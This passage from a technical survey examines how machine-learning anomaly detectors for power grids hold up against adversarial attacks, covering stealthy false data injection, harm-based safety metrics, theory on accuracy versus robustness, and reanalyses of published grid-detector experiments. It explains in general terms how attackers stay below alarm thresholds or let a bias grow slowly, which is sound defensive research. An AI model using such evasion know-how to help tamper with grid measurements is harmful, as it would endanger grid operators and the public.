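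The detection rate of zero is pessimistic because this attacker knew more than a real one probably would and the simulation used the linear model of the grid. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which combining power balance, power limits and the residual test made a learned model harder to fool. Physical laws can therefore protect a detector, but an operator needs to test whether they do for a particular grid and set of meters.

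### Harmless misses, provoked alarms and invisible attacks

Adversarial safety depends on how much harm an attack does, whereas attacked accuracy counts every missed attack equally. If an attacker changes a voltage reading by 0.1% and the detector fails to flag it, attacked accuracy counts this as a miss, just as it would if the attacker had hidden an overloaded line, even though the small change does no harm. Zhang and colleagues also consider an attack on a grid model ineffective if it has no effect on the grid, even if it fools the model. They further require an attack to be stealthy, timely and consistent with the physics. However, small changes can add up if the attacker keeps making them in the same direction, so researchers need to assess the harm over a whole attack rather than one window at a time.

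A false alarm can do more damage than a miss. A relay is a protection device that opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. If a utility let a learned detector trip a relay, an attacker could disconnect a healthy line by altering normal readings to look like a fault. The detector's recall would be unchanged because it would have missed nothing. In a control room, the same false alarm might only take up a few minutes of an operator's time. A safety assessment therefore has to include the false alarms an attacker can provoke and the action each alarm triggers.

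A third difficulty is that some attacks change nothing in the data the detector reads, as when an intruder changes a value inside a message and the detector reads only headers. In the worst-case formula, δ is then zero, so the attack fits within any budget, even when ε is zero. On recordings of real control traffic, Hoque and colleagues measured recall of 0.87 to 0.98 for attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, but only 0.11 to 0.35 for attacks that manipulated values.

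Even if engineers hardened a header-based detector against every possible change to the headers, a false value in the message could still reach the operator. The model would resist evasion, but the grid would not be safe from false data. A useful safety claim therefore has to cover both the detector and the data it uses. The remedy here is to collect other data rather than train another model.

### The damage an undetected attacker can do

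The number of missed detections alone is therefore a poor measure of adversarial safety, because it includes the harmless change as a failure and leaves out the relay. It also depends on which attacks the tester chooses. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated this on a room-sized water-treatment plant in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They predicted the water's acidity from the plant's past behaviour and compared the prediction with the sensor reading. A stateless test raised an alarm whenever a single deviation was too large. A stateful test kept a running total, so a series of small deviations could also raise an alarm. They set each test to a false-alarm probability of 1%.

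Both tests detected a falsified acidity reading that made the controller keep pumping acid into the water. Only the stateful test detected a tampered pump that reported being off while it ran. The stateful test also detected several random attacks, and Urbina and colleagues note that its detection rate on attacks like these would be 100%. These results don't cover an attacker who knows the test and stays below its threshold, for whom the detection rate is zero by definition with any detector.

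Urbina and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker will stay undetected and ask how much damage is still possible. For each alarm threshold, they calculate the largest deviation in the physical process that an undetected attacker can cause and the expected time between false alarms. They then plot the deviation against the time between false alarms to get a curve. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets an undetected attacker cause a larger deviation. In their poster, *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, they judge the detector with the lower curve to be better, because an undetected attacker can do less damage for the same number of false alarms.

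The horizontal axis is easy to relate to the false-alarm rate. If a detector scores half-minute windows and wrongly flags 1% of them, false alarms come 50 minutes apart on average. The axis shows how often the detector would disturb an operator. The vertical axis can use a unit that engineers understand, such as metres of water in a tank or megawatts on a line.

In their experiments, stateful tests limited the damage better than stateless ones at the same level of false alarms, although most earlier researchers had used stateless tests. To see why, suppose a detector predicts each reading from the one before, and normal deviations average a little under 1 unit. A stateless test with a threshold of 3 units lets an attacker shift the readings by almost 3 units each time, or nearly 300 units over 100 readings. A stateful test might subtract 1 unit from each deviation, add the remainder to a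 running total and raise an alarm when the total reaches 5. The attacker could then shift the readings by no more than 105 units over the same period.

Keeping a running total limits a patient attacker but does not stop one. Hoque and colleagues' forecasting test also keeps such a total, but they found that a bias could get past it by growing slowly enough, because the forecast adapted to the trend. Urbina and colleagues found that the damage could depend on the process's control algorithm, so engineers may be able to improve safety without changing the detector.

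The curve covers only harm from attackers who stay hidden, but a fast attack might do its damage before anyone could respond to the alarm. The time between false alarms refers to normal operation, so it excludes false alarms that an attacker provokes. The calculation also requires a physical quantity that the attacker can push away from its normal value, so it can't be applied to a detector of suspicious logins, for example.

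### Measuring stealth and impact together

Another approach is to run a set of attacks and measure how often each escapes detection and how much it distorts the operator's picture of the grid. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) did this for eight attacks and ten learned detectors in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a neural network that learns to produce realistic data. They simulated a standard 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. Only 87 buses had sensors, and the attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of them. In the attack they designed, the attacker could use past and present readings from the controlled sensors but had no model of the grid and no access to the estimator or the detectors.

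Each detector's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Averaged over the ten detectors and all levels of access, the attack escaped detection 84% of the time. A detector that raised alarms at random in 5% of cases would miss 95% of attacks, so the ten did only slightly better than chance. Their average AUC was 0.59, although their training data included examples of all eight attacks. The attack also passed the usual residual test about 83% of the time.

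Islam and colleagues measured the attack's impact by comparing the estimated demand at each bus with and without the attack, adding up the differences and dividing by total demand. This load misperception averaged 22%, or about 4.1 gigawatts. A megawatt that seems to move from one bus to another counts twice in the sum, so 4.1 gigawatts corresponds to roughly 2 gigawatts of demand appearing at the wrong bus.

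None of the other seven attacks combined stealth and impact as well as the one by Islam and colleagues. Two produced misperception of 150% and 190%, but the learned detectors caught nearly all of those attempts. BIM had the next-highest escape rate, at 57%, but little impact. Islam and colleagues multiplied the escape rate by the misperception to get a combined score. Their attack averaged 18.7%, compared with 5.6% for the next best.

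The detector that did best overall used the grid's physics as well as the readings. It missed an average of 11% of attempts across all eight attacks and about 3% for random falsification, but it missed 74% of attempts with the new attack. An operator who had tested it only on random falsification would have badly overestimated its safety.

The combined score can hide differences in stealth and impact. When the attacker controlled all the sensors, the new attack scored 23.9% and its closest rival 22.4%, but the learned detectors caught 88% of the rival's attempts and only 22% of the new attack's. The rival scored nearly as high because it caused much larger distortion. An operator who can respond to an alarm in time would consider the new attack far more dangerous, so the escape rate and the impact should be reported separately.

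The 84% could also be higher for an attack that adapted to the detectors, since this one did not adapt to any of them. But the harm to a real grid is uncertain. The errors at different buses largely cancelled, so the average error in total demand would have led operators to schedule only about 15 megawatts too much or too little generation. Operators could still misjudge which lines are overloaded if demand appears to be in the wrong place. Islam and colleagues did not simulate the operators' decisions, and their results come from a single test grid and have not yet been peer-reviewed.

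## The argument that accuracy and resistance to attack conflict

Many machine-learning researchers expect more accurate models to be easier to fool, or expect models to lose accuracy when they are made to resist attack. They often call both ideas "the trade-off", but the two claims are separate and would lead a grid operator to different decisions.

### Two separate claims

The between-models claim is that, among detectors that have not been hardened (changed to raise their accuracy under attack), those with higher clean accuracy are easier to fool. An operator who believed this would distrust the detector with the highest clean accuracy.

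The hardening claim is that a detector is less accurate on clean data after hardening than before. An operator who believed it would have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose hardening lowers every detector's clean accuracy by three points, but a well-designed detector starts out better than a poor one both on clean data and under attack. Then the hardening claim is true, but the claim that more accurate detectors are more fragile is false. It is also possible that the hardening claim is false and the other is true. Accurate detectors might be fragile only because ordinary training does not penalize reliance on fragile cues, and hardening might shift them to equally good cues that are harder to manipulate.

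Research on image recognition offers some evidence on how accuracy relates to resistance to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes to an image could fool the more accurate ones. The curve fitted to one attack implies that fooling a classifier with 80% accuracy takes a change only about a third as large as fooling one with 60%. But the curve puts the required change at zero for 86% accuracy, so it cannot hold for much better models.

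However, among 98 hardened models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the ten with the highest accuracy under attack were also more accurate than average on clean images. They averaged 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98, but that was still about six points below the best unhardened model. The figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected published results for 186 hardened models.

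### The argument from weak cues

The best-known argument for a conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It has four premises:

1. Many weak cues each reveal a little about the correct label, and together they reveal almost everything.
2. A model trained for accuracy uses these cues, because any cue related to the label helps.
3. An attacker can shift all the cues slightly, so that together they point to the wrong label.
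4. The information that the attacker cannot shift is less accurate than the weak cues combined.

If all four hold, the accurate model fails under attack. A hardened model has to ignore the weak cues, so it loses accuracy.

Suppose a grid anomaly detector has one physical check that is right for 90% of windows and that no attacker can influence. It also has 100 weak cues, such as a slightly wider spread of voltages or a small change in packet timing. Each cue averages +0.2 in anomalous windows and −0.2 in normal ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, each cue is right only 58% of the time.

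If the cues vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its expected value is then two standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. But an attacker could shift every cue towards the wrong answer.

| Shift in each cue | Accuracy of the cue average | Accuracy of the physical check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 90% |
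| 0.07 | 90.3% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 84.1% | 90% |
| 0.20 | 50.0% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 90% |

A shift of 0.4 is less than half the normal variation of a single cue, so no cue would look strange by itself, but the shift reverses the average. If the attacker alters only anomalous windows, the detector flags 2.3% of them, the same rate at which it flags normal windows.

The two detectors perform equally well at a shift of about 0.07. An operator who expects smaller shifts should prefer the weak cues, even under attack, and one who expects larger shifts should prefer the check. Whether accuracy and safety conflict depends on how large a shift the attacker can make.

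Even without an attack, relying on the check alone would also raise the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 10%, an increase that the accuracy figures don't show.

A detector that combines the check with the cues is still vulnerable to attack. The most accurate way to weigh them is right 98.8% of the time on clean data, but only 6.7% of the time when the attacker shifts every cue by 0.4. The cues are so informative that they usually outweigh the check when the two disagree.

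Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier on data of this kind. If the unshiftable cue is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is δ, then an attacker who can shift each weak cue by at least twice its mean can hold attacked accuracy to at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, a detector with 97.7% clean accuracy cannot exceed about 20% accuracy under attack. An attacker can shift the cues in an anomalous window on which the check is right. The check then indicates an anomaly and the cues indicate normal operation, just as in a normal window on which the check is wrong. An accurate detector has to label such windows as normal, so it misses the attack. The limit is nine times the detector's 2.3% clean error rate because the check is right nine times as often as it is wrong.

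More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a detector that knows the data distribution perfectly. But the theorem covers only data with this structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, accordingly presents the result as showing that some distributions have this trade-off. Whether grid data do has to be tested empirically.

### Ordinary error and boundary error

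Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

attacked error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of windows that the detector gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a change within the budget can push across its decision boundary, the dividing line between its labels. In the grid example with a shift of 0.1, the cue average has an ordinary error of 2.3% and a boundary error of 13.6%, for a total of 15.9%. The physical check has an ordinary error of 10% and no boundary error.

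The split shows why the between-models claim can be false. A more accurate detector has less ordinary error, so it also has less error under attack unless its boundary error is larger by at least as much.

It also helps to explain what hardening does. The usual method is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly search for the most damaging change to each training example and train the model on the result:

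min over f of the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Zhang, Xing and colleagues' method, TRADES, separates the two goals:

min over f of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term penalises wrong labels on unaltered data. The second penalises the model if its output changes when an attacker turns x into a nearby x′, and so pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts. Engineers can raise it to get more resistance to attack, usually at the cost of clean accuracy. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10:

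| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight on resistance increases, each point gained under attack requires a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 gained 15 points under attack and lost 3.4 points of clean accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 gained one point and lost two. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 gained 4.6 points and lost only a quarter of a point. An operator who hears that hardening reduces accuracy should therefore ask for results at several weights, because a moderate setting may offer a much better trade-off than the strongest one.

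Maximising accuracy under attack can even produce a useless model. Zhang, Xing and colleagues describe data in which two classes alternate in stripes so narrow that an attacker can always move a data point into the neighbouring stripe. The classifier that is most accurate without an attack makes no errors, but under attack it gets every case wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, attacked or not, and no classifier does better under attack. In a control room, such a detector would either never raise an alarm or raise one constantly.

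### Whether the classes are far enough apart

The classes in the striped data touch, so there is no room for a safe boundary between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argued that classes of real images do not touch, which challenges the premise that a small shift can make one class look like the other.

Classes are r-separated if every example is at least 2r away from every example of another class. A classifier can then be perfectly accurate and resist every change smaller than r by choosing the class with the nearest example. An example altered by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same.

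Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. Classes in the other three datasets were also separated by much more than twice their budgets, once the researchers excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. They concluded that the trade-off in image recognition comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

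Their experiments support part of this. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. This raised a TRADES model's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Because both figures rose, the original model had not reached the limit of what was possible. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on clean images, at 96.7%.

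However, distances between recorded examples can give a false sense of safety. Suppose engineers in the grid example collected 1,000 normal and 1,000 anomalous windows. With 100 noisy cues, the closest two windows of opposite classes would typically differ by about 2.2 in at least one cue. A shift of 0.4 still defeats every highly accurate detector on these data, although it is much smaller than that gap. The recorded windows are far apart only because there are few of them in a space with 100 dimensions. A classifier could memorise them and resist every shift of 0.4 to them, but it would fail on new windows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover the recorded images and do not guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution.

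*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a related objection. People recognise images accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, so a classifier with both qualities must exist, but that doesn't mean a computer can learn one from the available data.

Grid data also give reasons to doubt that the classes are separate. A falsified reading can be arbitrarily close to the true one, and an attack that grows slowly is at first indistinguishable from normal operation. Separation is more plausible if engineers count only attacks large enough to do harm, but they would then have to show that every harmful attack differs from all normal operation by more than twice the budget.

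### Whether more data would close the gap

Another explanation for the gap is that models need more data to resist attack than to be accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that each form a bell-shaped cluster. They chose a case in which one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. To reach the same accuracy under attack with a fixed budget, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input variables. Quadrupling the variables therefore about doubles the data needed.

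They saw signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of new ones. It classified about 87% of new images correctly when they were not attacked, so the attack caused most of its errors on the attacked ones.

A shortage of data can also explain why hardening lowers clean accuracy, even if a perfect model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that adding correctly labelled training examples can make a model worse. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₃, and the model is trained only on the case (0, 0, 1) with a fitting method that prefers small weights. This case gives no information about x₁ and x₂, so both get a weight of zero. Engineers then add the case (1, 1, 0), for which the right answer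 is 1, and the method gives x₁ and x₂ a weight of 0.5 each. The weight on x₁ is now closer to its correct value, but x₂ now affects the predictions when it should not. If x₂ varies much more than x₁ in ordinary data, the model's predictions get worse overall.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. They also studied robust self-training, in which engineers train an ordinary model, use it to label a large amount of unlabelled data, and then train a hardened model on all the data. They proved that this removes the trade-off in noiseless linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images compared with adversarial training alone.

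That is attractive for grids, which have few labelled attacks but years of unlabelled readings. The second term of TRADES needs no labels either. But nearly all the unlabelled readings would come from normal operation, so training on them would help a detector avoid false alarms much more than it would help it recognise attacks.

It is also uncertain how far more data would help. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few images, and reduced it when there were many. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap, and reports in its title that more data can help or hurt. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the network design behind modern language models.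 It proves that, on data from bell-shaped clusters, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

These results are compatible if the gap has two parts. More data can remove the part that comes from imperfect learning, but not the part that comes from useful cues that an attacker can easily shift. An operator with a small dataset would face both and may be unable to tell them apart.

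### Whether physics stops the attacker

Grid engineers object that an attacker may be unable to shift all the weak cues, an objection that matters less for images. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the attacker can change every input, and note that the right set of permitted changes is "domain specific". For a grid, that set would include only feasible attacks.

In the example, the attack is much weaker when the attacker has limited access. If the attacker can shift only 25 of the 100 cues by 0.4, the cue average is still right 84% of the time. The average remains more accurate than the physical check as long as the attacker controls fewer than about 18 cues.

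Authentication also reduces the accuracy lost to hardening. Suppose it reliably protects 50 of the 100 cues. A hardened detector can ignore the other 50 and combine the protected ones with the physical check, which makes it right 96.1% of the time, whether or not it is attacked. The most accurate detector that uses all the cues is right 98.8% of the time on clean data, so hardening lowers accuracy by 2.7 points. If the attacker could reach every cue, the hardened detector would have only the check, and hardening would lower accuracy by 8.8 points. Ordinary network security can therefore reduce the conflict without any change to the training method.

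Physical laws are a less reliable source of protection, since they still permit large coordinated changes. The physical check in the example is also a convenient assumption, because stealthy false data injection gets past the residual test, which is a real check of this kind. If an attacker can do that, the cue that a hardened detector relies on most may fail. Before training a detector to rely on a physical check, engineers need to establish that an attacker cannot satisfy it with false data.

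### Recent theory and benchmarks

A new theorem suggests that defending against attacks with a small budget, ε, need not reduce accuracy much. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary that is best on clean data with the boundary that is best under attack, assuming that a model can represent a boundary of any shape. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners, so the conflict disappears as the budget shrinks to zero.

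This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Their theorem also allows models of any shape, but it concerns budgets large enough to reverse the weak cues. A small shift does little harm in the grid example too. The theorem is also about how far the boundary moves, and the effect on accuracy depends on how many windows lie between its old and new positions.

The result is harder to apply to a detector trained on real recordings. The finite-data guarantee requires a number of examples that grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d), where d is the number of inputs. For a detector with 34 inputs, like that of Hoque and colleagues, and a budget ε of 0.1, that is on the order of 10⁵¹ windows, ignoring constants. A detector might do well with far fewer, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

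Benchmarks give a more practical measure of progress. Bunzel compared the average clean accuracy of the hardened models published each year with that of the best ordinary model available at the time. The table gives the difference for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

| Year | Gap on CIFAR-10 (points) | Gap on ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.4 | no models |
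| 2019 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 11.1 | no models |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 13.7 |

The gap has more than halved on ImageNet since 2020 and nearly halved on CIFAR-10. The small gap on CIFAR-10 in 2018 is misleading, because ordinary models were much weaker then. Accuracy under attack rose from 47% for Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network in 2018 to 75% for the best model in Bunzel's collection, which had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough, but both kinds of accuracy clearly improved.

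Part of the gap in the table reflects differences in design between hardened and ordinary models. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a similar design, the hardened ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With a weaker attacker, the difference on CIFAR-10 was 3.5 points. A few hardened models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by less than half a point. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

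The newest models in the collection date from 2024, so it can't be used to judge whether later methods have narrowed the gap further. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. The loss of accuracy also varies so much between image datasets that these figures can't be used to predict the loss for a grid, which has to be measured on grid data.

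### Detectors trained only on normal data

The argument from weak cues concerns classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks. For forecasters and autoencoders, which learn only from normal data, higher accuracy can mean that the model accepts a narrower range of data as normal, which makes attacks harder to hide.

Suppose two forecasters predict the power flow on a line, one with a typical error of 2 megawatts and the other with a typical error of 1 megawatt. Each raises an alarm when the reading differs from its prediction by more than three times its typical error. If the errors are normally distributed, both have a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

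| | Typical error of 2 MW | Typical error of 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 6 MW | 3 MW |
| Recall for a reading falsified by 4 MW | 16% | 84% |
| Largest deviation from the prediction without an alarm | 6 MW | 3 MW |

The better forecaster catches more of the false readings and halves the deviation that an attacker can hide. Accuracy and adversarial safety improve together because this forecaster predicts normal behaviour better, without adding cues that an attacker can exploit. Lowering the first forecaster's threshold to 3 megawatts would also limit the attacker, but it would raise that forecaster's false-alarm rate to about 13%.

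The tighter model does make false alarms easier to provoke, because an attacker has to alter a typical normal reading by only 3 megawatts instead of 6. How much that matters depends on the action the alarm triggers.

The example also assumes that the anomaly score changes no faster than the reading, but a neural network can amplify small changes. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast a network's output could change near each CIFAR-10 image. The average was 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for one hardened with TRADES. Those networks were classifiers, but a network that calculates an anomaly score can be just as sensitive. An attacker may then be able to lower the score without making the data more normal.

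*Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) reports that tiny changes to the input reduced the AUC of earlier detectors of unfamiliar images to nearly zero, meaning that they ranked almost every normal image as more suspicious than almost every anomalous one. The attacker in these tests could alter both normal and anomalous images, whereas an intruder hiding an attack on a grid needs to alter only the anomalous data.

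Hardening such a detector against attack may still reduce its accuracy somewhat. *RODEO* (2025) presents a method that trains on normal images and is designed to resist attack. It outperformed earlier detectors by a wide margin under strong attacks, and the paper describes a slight decrease in performance on clean data as acceptable where resistance to attack is crucial. Engineers therefore need to test separately how closely a grid forecaster or autoencoder predicts normal data and how much its score moves when an attacker makes a small change.

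## Whether more accurate grid detectors are easier to fool

Testing whether more accurate detectors are easier to fool requires comparing several unhardened grid detectors trained on the same data and attacked in the same way. Cali and colleagues made such a comparison using PMU data. They called for research into a trade-off between accuracy and safety from attack but did not measure one, and in their results the more accurate detectors were mostly harder to fool.

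### Four forecasters on PMU data

Cali and colleagues took readings of voltage, angle, power flow and frequency from Statnett, which runs the Norwegian transmission grid, and from the Texas Synchrophasor Network. Together, the sources hold more than 50 million data points. The paper also refers to a single dataset, so it is unclear how much each source contributed to the results.

The study trained four neural networks. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short patterns in a stretch of data. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the data in order and retains information from earlier values. A Bi-LSTM processes the stretch in both directions, and a C-LSTM feeds the output of a convolutional layer into an LSTM.

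Each network forecasts the next reading. The detector smooths the forecast errors and raises an alarm when they exceed their average by a set number of standard deviations, between 2 and 10. The researchers trained each network once on raw data and once on data with the noise filtered out.

They then attacked the networks with BIM, PGD, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and the Madry attack. MIM resembles BIM but carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The Madry attack runs PGD from several random starting points and keeps the most damaging result. They ran each attack at ten budgets, from 0.41 to 4.08. The table shows the undefended networks' F1 scores on clean data and their mean squared forecasting error under PGD.

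| Network | F1, noise filtered | F1, raw data | Error at ε = 0.41 | Error at ε = 2.04 | Error at ε = 4.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-LSTM | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.57 | 1.56 | 4.31 |
| Bi-LSTM | 96.3% | 87.7% | 1.46 | 3.29 | 6.14 |
| LSTM | 95.5% | 86.7% | 2.04 | 4.01 | 6.97 |
| CNN | 90.7% | 89.7% | 1.09 | 2.06 | 8.88 |

The C-LSTM had the highest F1 on filtered data and the lowest error under PGD attacks at all ten budgets. The other three networks showed no consistent pattern across budgets. The CNN had the lowest F1 but the second-lowest error at small budgets. At the largest budget, networks with higher F1 had lower error across all four.

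The other attacks complicate this slightly. The C-LSTM had the lowest error in 32 of the 40 combinations of attack and budget, and the CNN had the lowest in the other eight, four of which were Madry attacks with large budgets. At a budget of 4.08, for example, the Madry attack raised the C-LSTM's error to 4.3 and the CNN's to only 2.4, but PGD raised the CNN's to 8.9. The Madry attack keeps the worst of several PGD runs, so it should do about as much damage as PGD. Its weaker result here probably means it failed to find the changes that hurt the CNN most.

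A real attacker could use whichever method worked best, so the fairest figure for each network is the highest error that any of the four attacks produced. The C-LSTM had the lowest such error at every budget.

The LSTM had the highest error among the undefended networks in 39 of the 40 combinations, although Cali and colleagues wrote that it consistently had the lowest error against all four attacks. Their claim roughly fits the networks they defended with distillation, but only at budgets of about 2.45 and above. Distillation trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first.

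### Forecasting error and missed anomalies

The error under attack measures how far an attacker can push a forecast from the truth, not how many anomalies the detector misses, and the two can move in opposite directions. This detector raises an alarm when the forecast error is large, and all four attacks were designed to make that error as large as possible. An attacker who wants to hide a false reading needs the error to be small, so the forecast must agree with the false reading. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether attackers can trigger false alarms than about whether they can avoid detection.

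The ranking is uncertain even for false alarms, because each network's alarm threshold depends on its usual forecast error. If the C-LSTM normally forecasts very well, its threshold is low, and an error of 0.57 might trigger its alarm more easily than an error of 2.04 would trigger the LSTM's.

The forecast errors on unaltered data would help settle whether more accurate models are easier to fool. Cali and colleagues describe such a baseline and judge robustness by the rise above it, but their tables omit it. The best substitute is the rise in error from the smallest attack budget to the largest. Under PGD, the C-LSTM's error rose by 3.7, the smallest increase of the four models, but it grew 7.6-fold, compared with 3.4-fold for the LSTM. Whether the C-LSTM looks more resistant than the LSTM therefore depends on whether the rise is measured in absolute or proportional terms.

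The budgets are also hard to interpret. The paper lists attack settings with budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 and at most 40 steps of 0.01 each. Those steps can move a reading by no more than 0.4 from where the attack starts, which is less than the smallest budget in the results, so the reported attacks must have used other settings. Their size depends on how the data were scaled. A budget of 4.08 would allow changes about four times as large as the entire range if the readings ran from 0 to 1, or changes of about four standard deviations if they were measured in standard deviations. Neither change would be subtle, so the results at small budgets matter most for an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

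Some of the clean scores contain errors too. The C-LSTM's F1 on raw data is given as 96.84%, but F1 is an average of precision and recall, so it can't be higher than both (95.14% and 94.76%). Recalculating it gives 94.9%. Three other F1 scores, one for the C-LSTM and two for the CNN, are also inconsistent with their precision and recall. After correction, the C-LSTM still ranks first on both raw and filtered data, and the full ranking on filtered data is unchanged. On raw data, the other three networks score within about one point of one another, so their order means little.

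Distillation changed the ranking. Under PGD with a budget of 0.41, it reduced the error of all four networks, including the C-LSTM's from 0.57 to 0.11. With a budget of 4.08, it raised the C-LSTM's error from 4.3 to 10.6 and the Bi-LSTM's from 6.1 to 12.2, although the paper's text describes the improvement as consistent. The two networks with the highest F1 on filtered data therefore had the highest errors once defended, at least against very large changes.

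That reversal is weak evidence for the between-models claim because the claim concerns unhardened detectors. The attacks on the defended networks also seem to have missed the worst cases. The defended LSTM's error under PGD fell from 1.35 to 0.45 as the attack budget rose from 1.23 to 3.27. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. Cali and colleagues give no F1 for the defended networks, so readers cannot tell whether distillation changed their clean accuracy.

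In the one remaining comparison, the most accurate network was also the hardest to disturb. This counts against the idea that the most accurate detector must be the most fragile, but it is not enough to establish the opposite. With only four networks, the one that does best on clean data would also do best under attack a quarter of the time by chance. The C-LSTM also led the Bi-LSTM on filtered data by only about half a point of F1, and retraining might reverse that lead.

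### Three classifiers on a power-system testbed

*Penetrating the Power Grid* (Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek, 2025) tests classifiers and avoids the problem with forecasting error, because it measures the share of samples that each detector labels correctly. The data are recordings from a testbed with two generators and four circuit breakers, each controlled by a relay. Each sample combines 116 PMU measurements with 12 values from the control room's logs. The attacks include false commands to open a breaker, altered relay settings and injected data. The detectors have to distinguish attacks from benign events such as short circuits and line maintenance.

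The researchers compared a random forest, XGBoost (a widely used form of gradient boosting) and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each input as separate evidence. They gave half the data to the defender and half to an imagined insider, who knew which inputs the detector used but not which model. The insider developed two attacks, FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), on their own models and then tried them on the defender's. JSMA concentrates its changes on the most influential inputs.

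| Detector | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.001 | FGSM, ε = 0.05 | FGSM, ε = 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

The order is the same in every column. The most accurate classifier stayed the most accurate under attack, and the least accurate stayed last.

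XGBoost did lose more accuracy than the forest, dropping by 22.6 points at the largest FGSM budget compared with the forest's 16.7. But it still made fewer errors, because its error rate rose from only 5.4% to 28%, while the forest's rose from 15.3% to 32%. The drop in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which detector is safer. An operator choosing between the two would do better with XGBoost on clean data and in each of these attacks.

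XGBoost's advantage shrank as the attacks grew, from 9.9 points on clean data to 4.0 at the largest budget. A stronger attack might have eliminated it, so the between-models claim might hold for these two detectors against a more capable attacker. The Naive Bayes results don't support the claim, since that model had the lowest clean accuracy and also lost the most points at the largest budget. Its clean accuracy was only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing, as attacks and benign samples were equally common in the test data.

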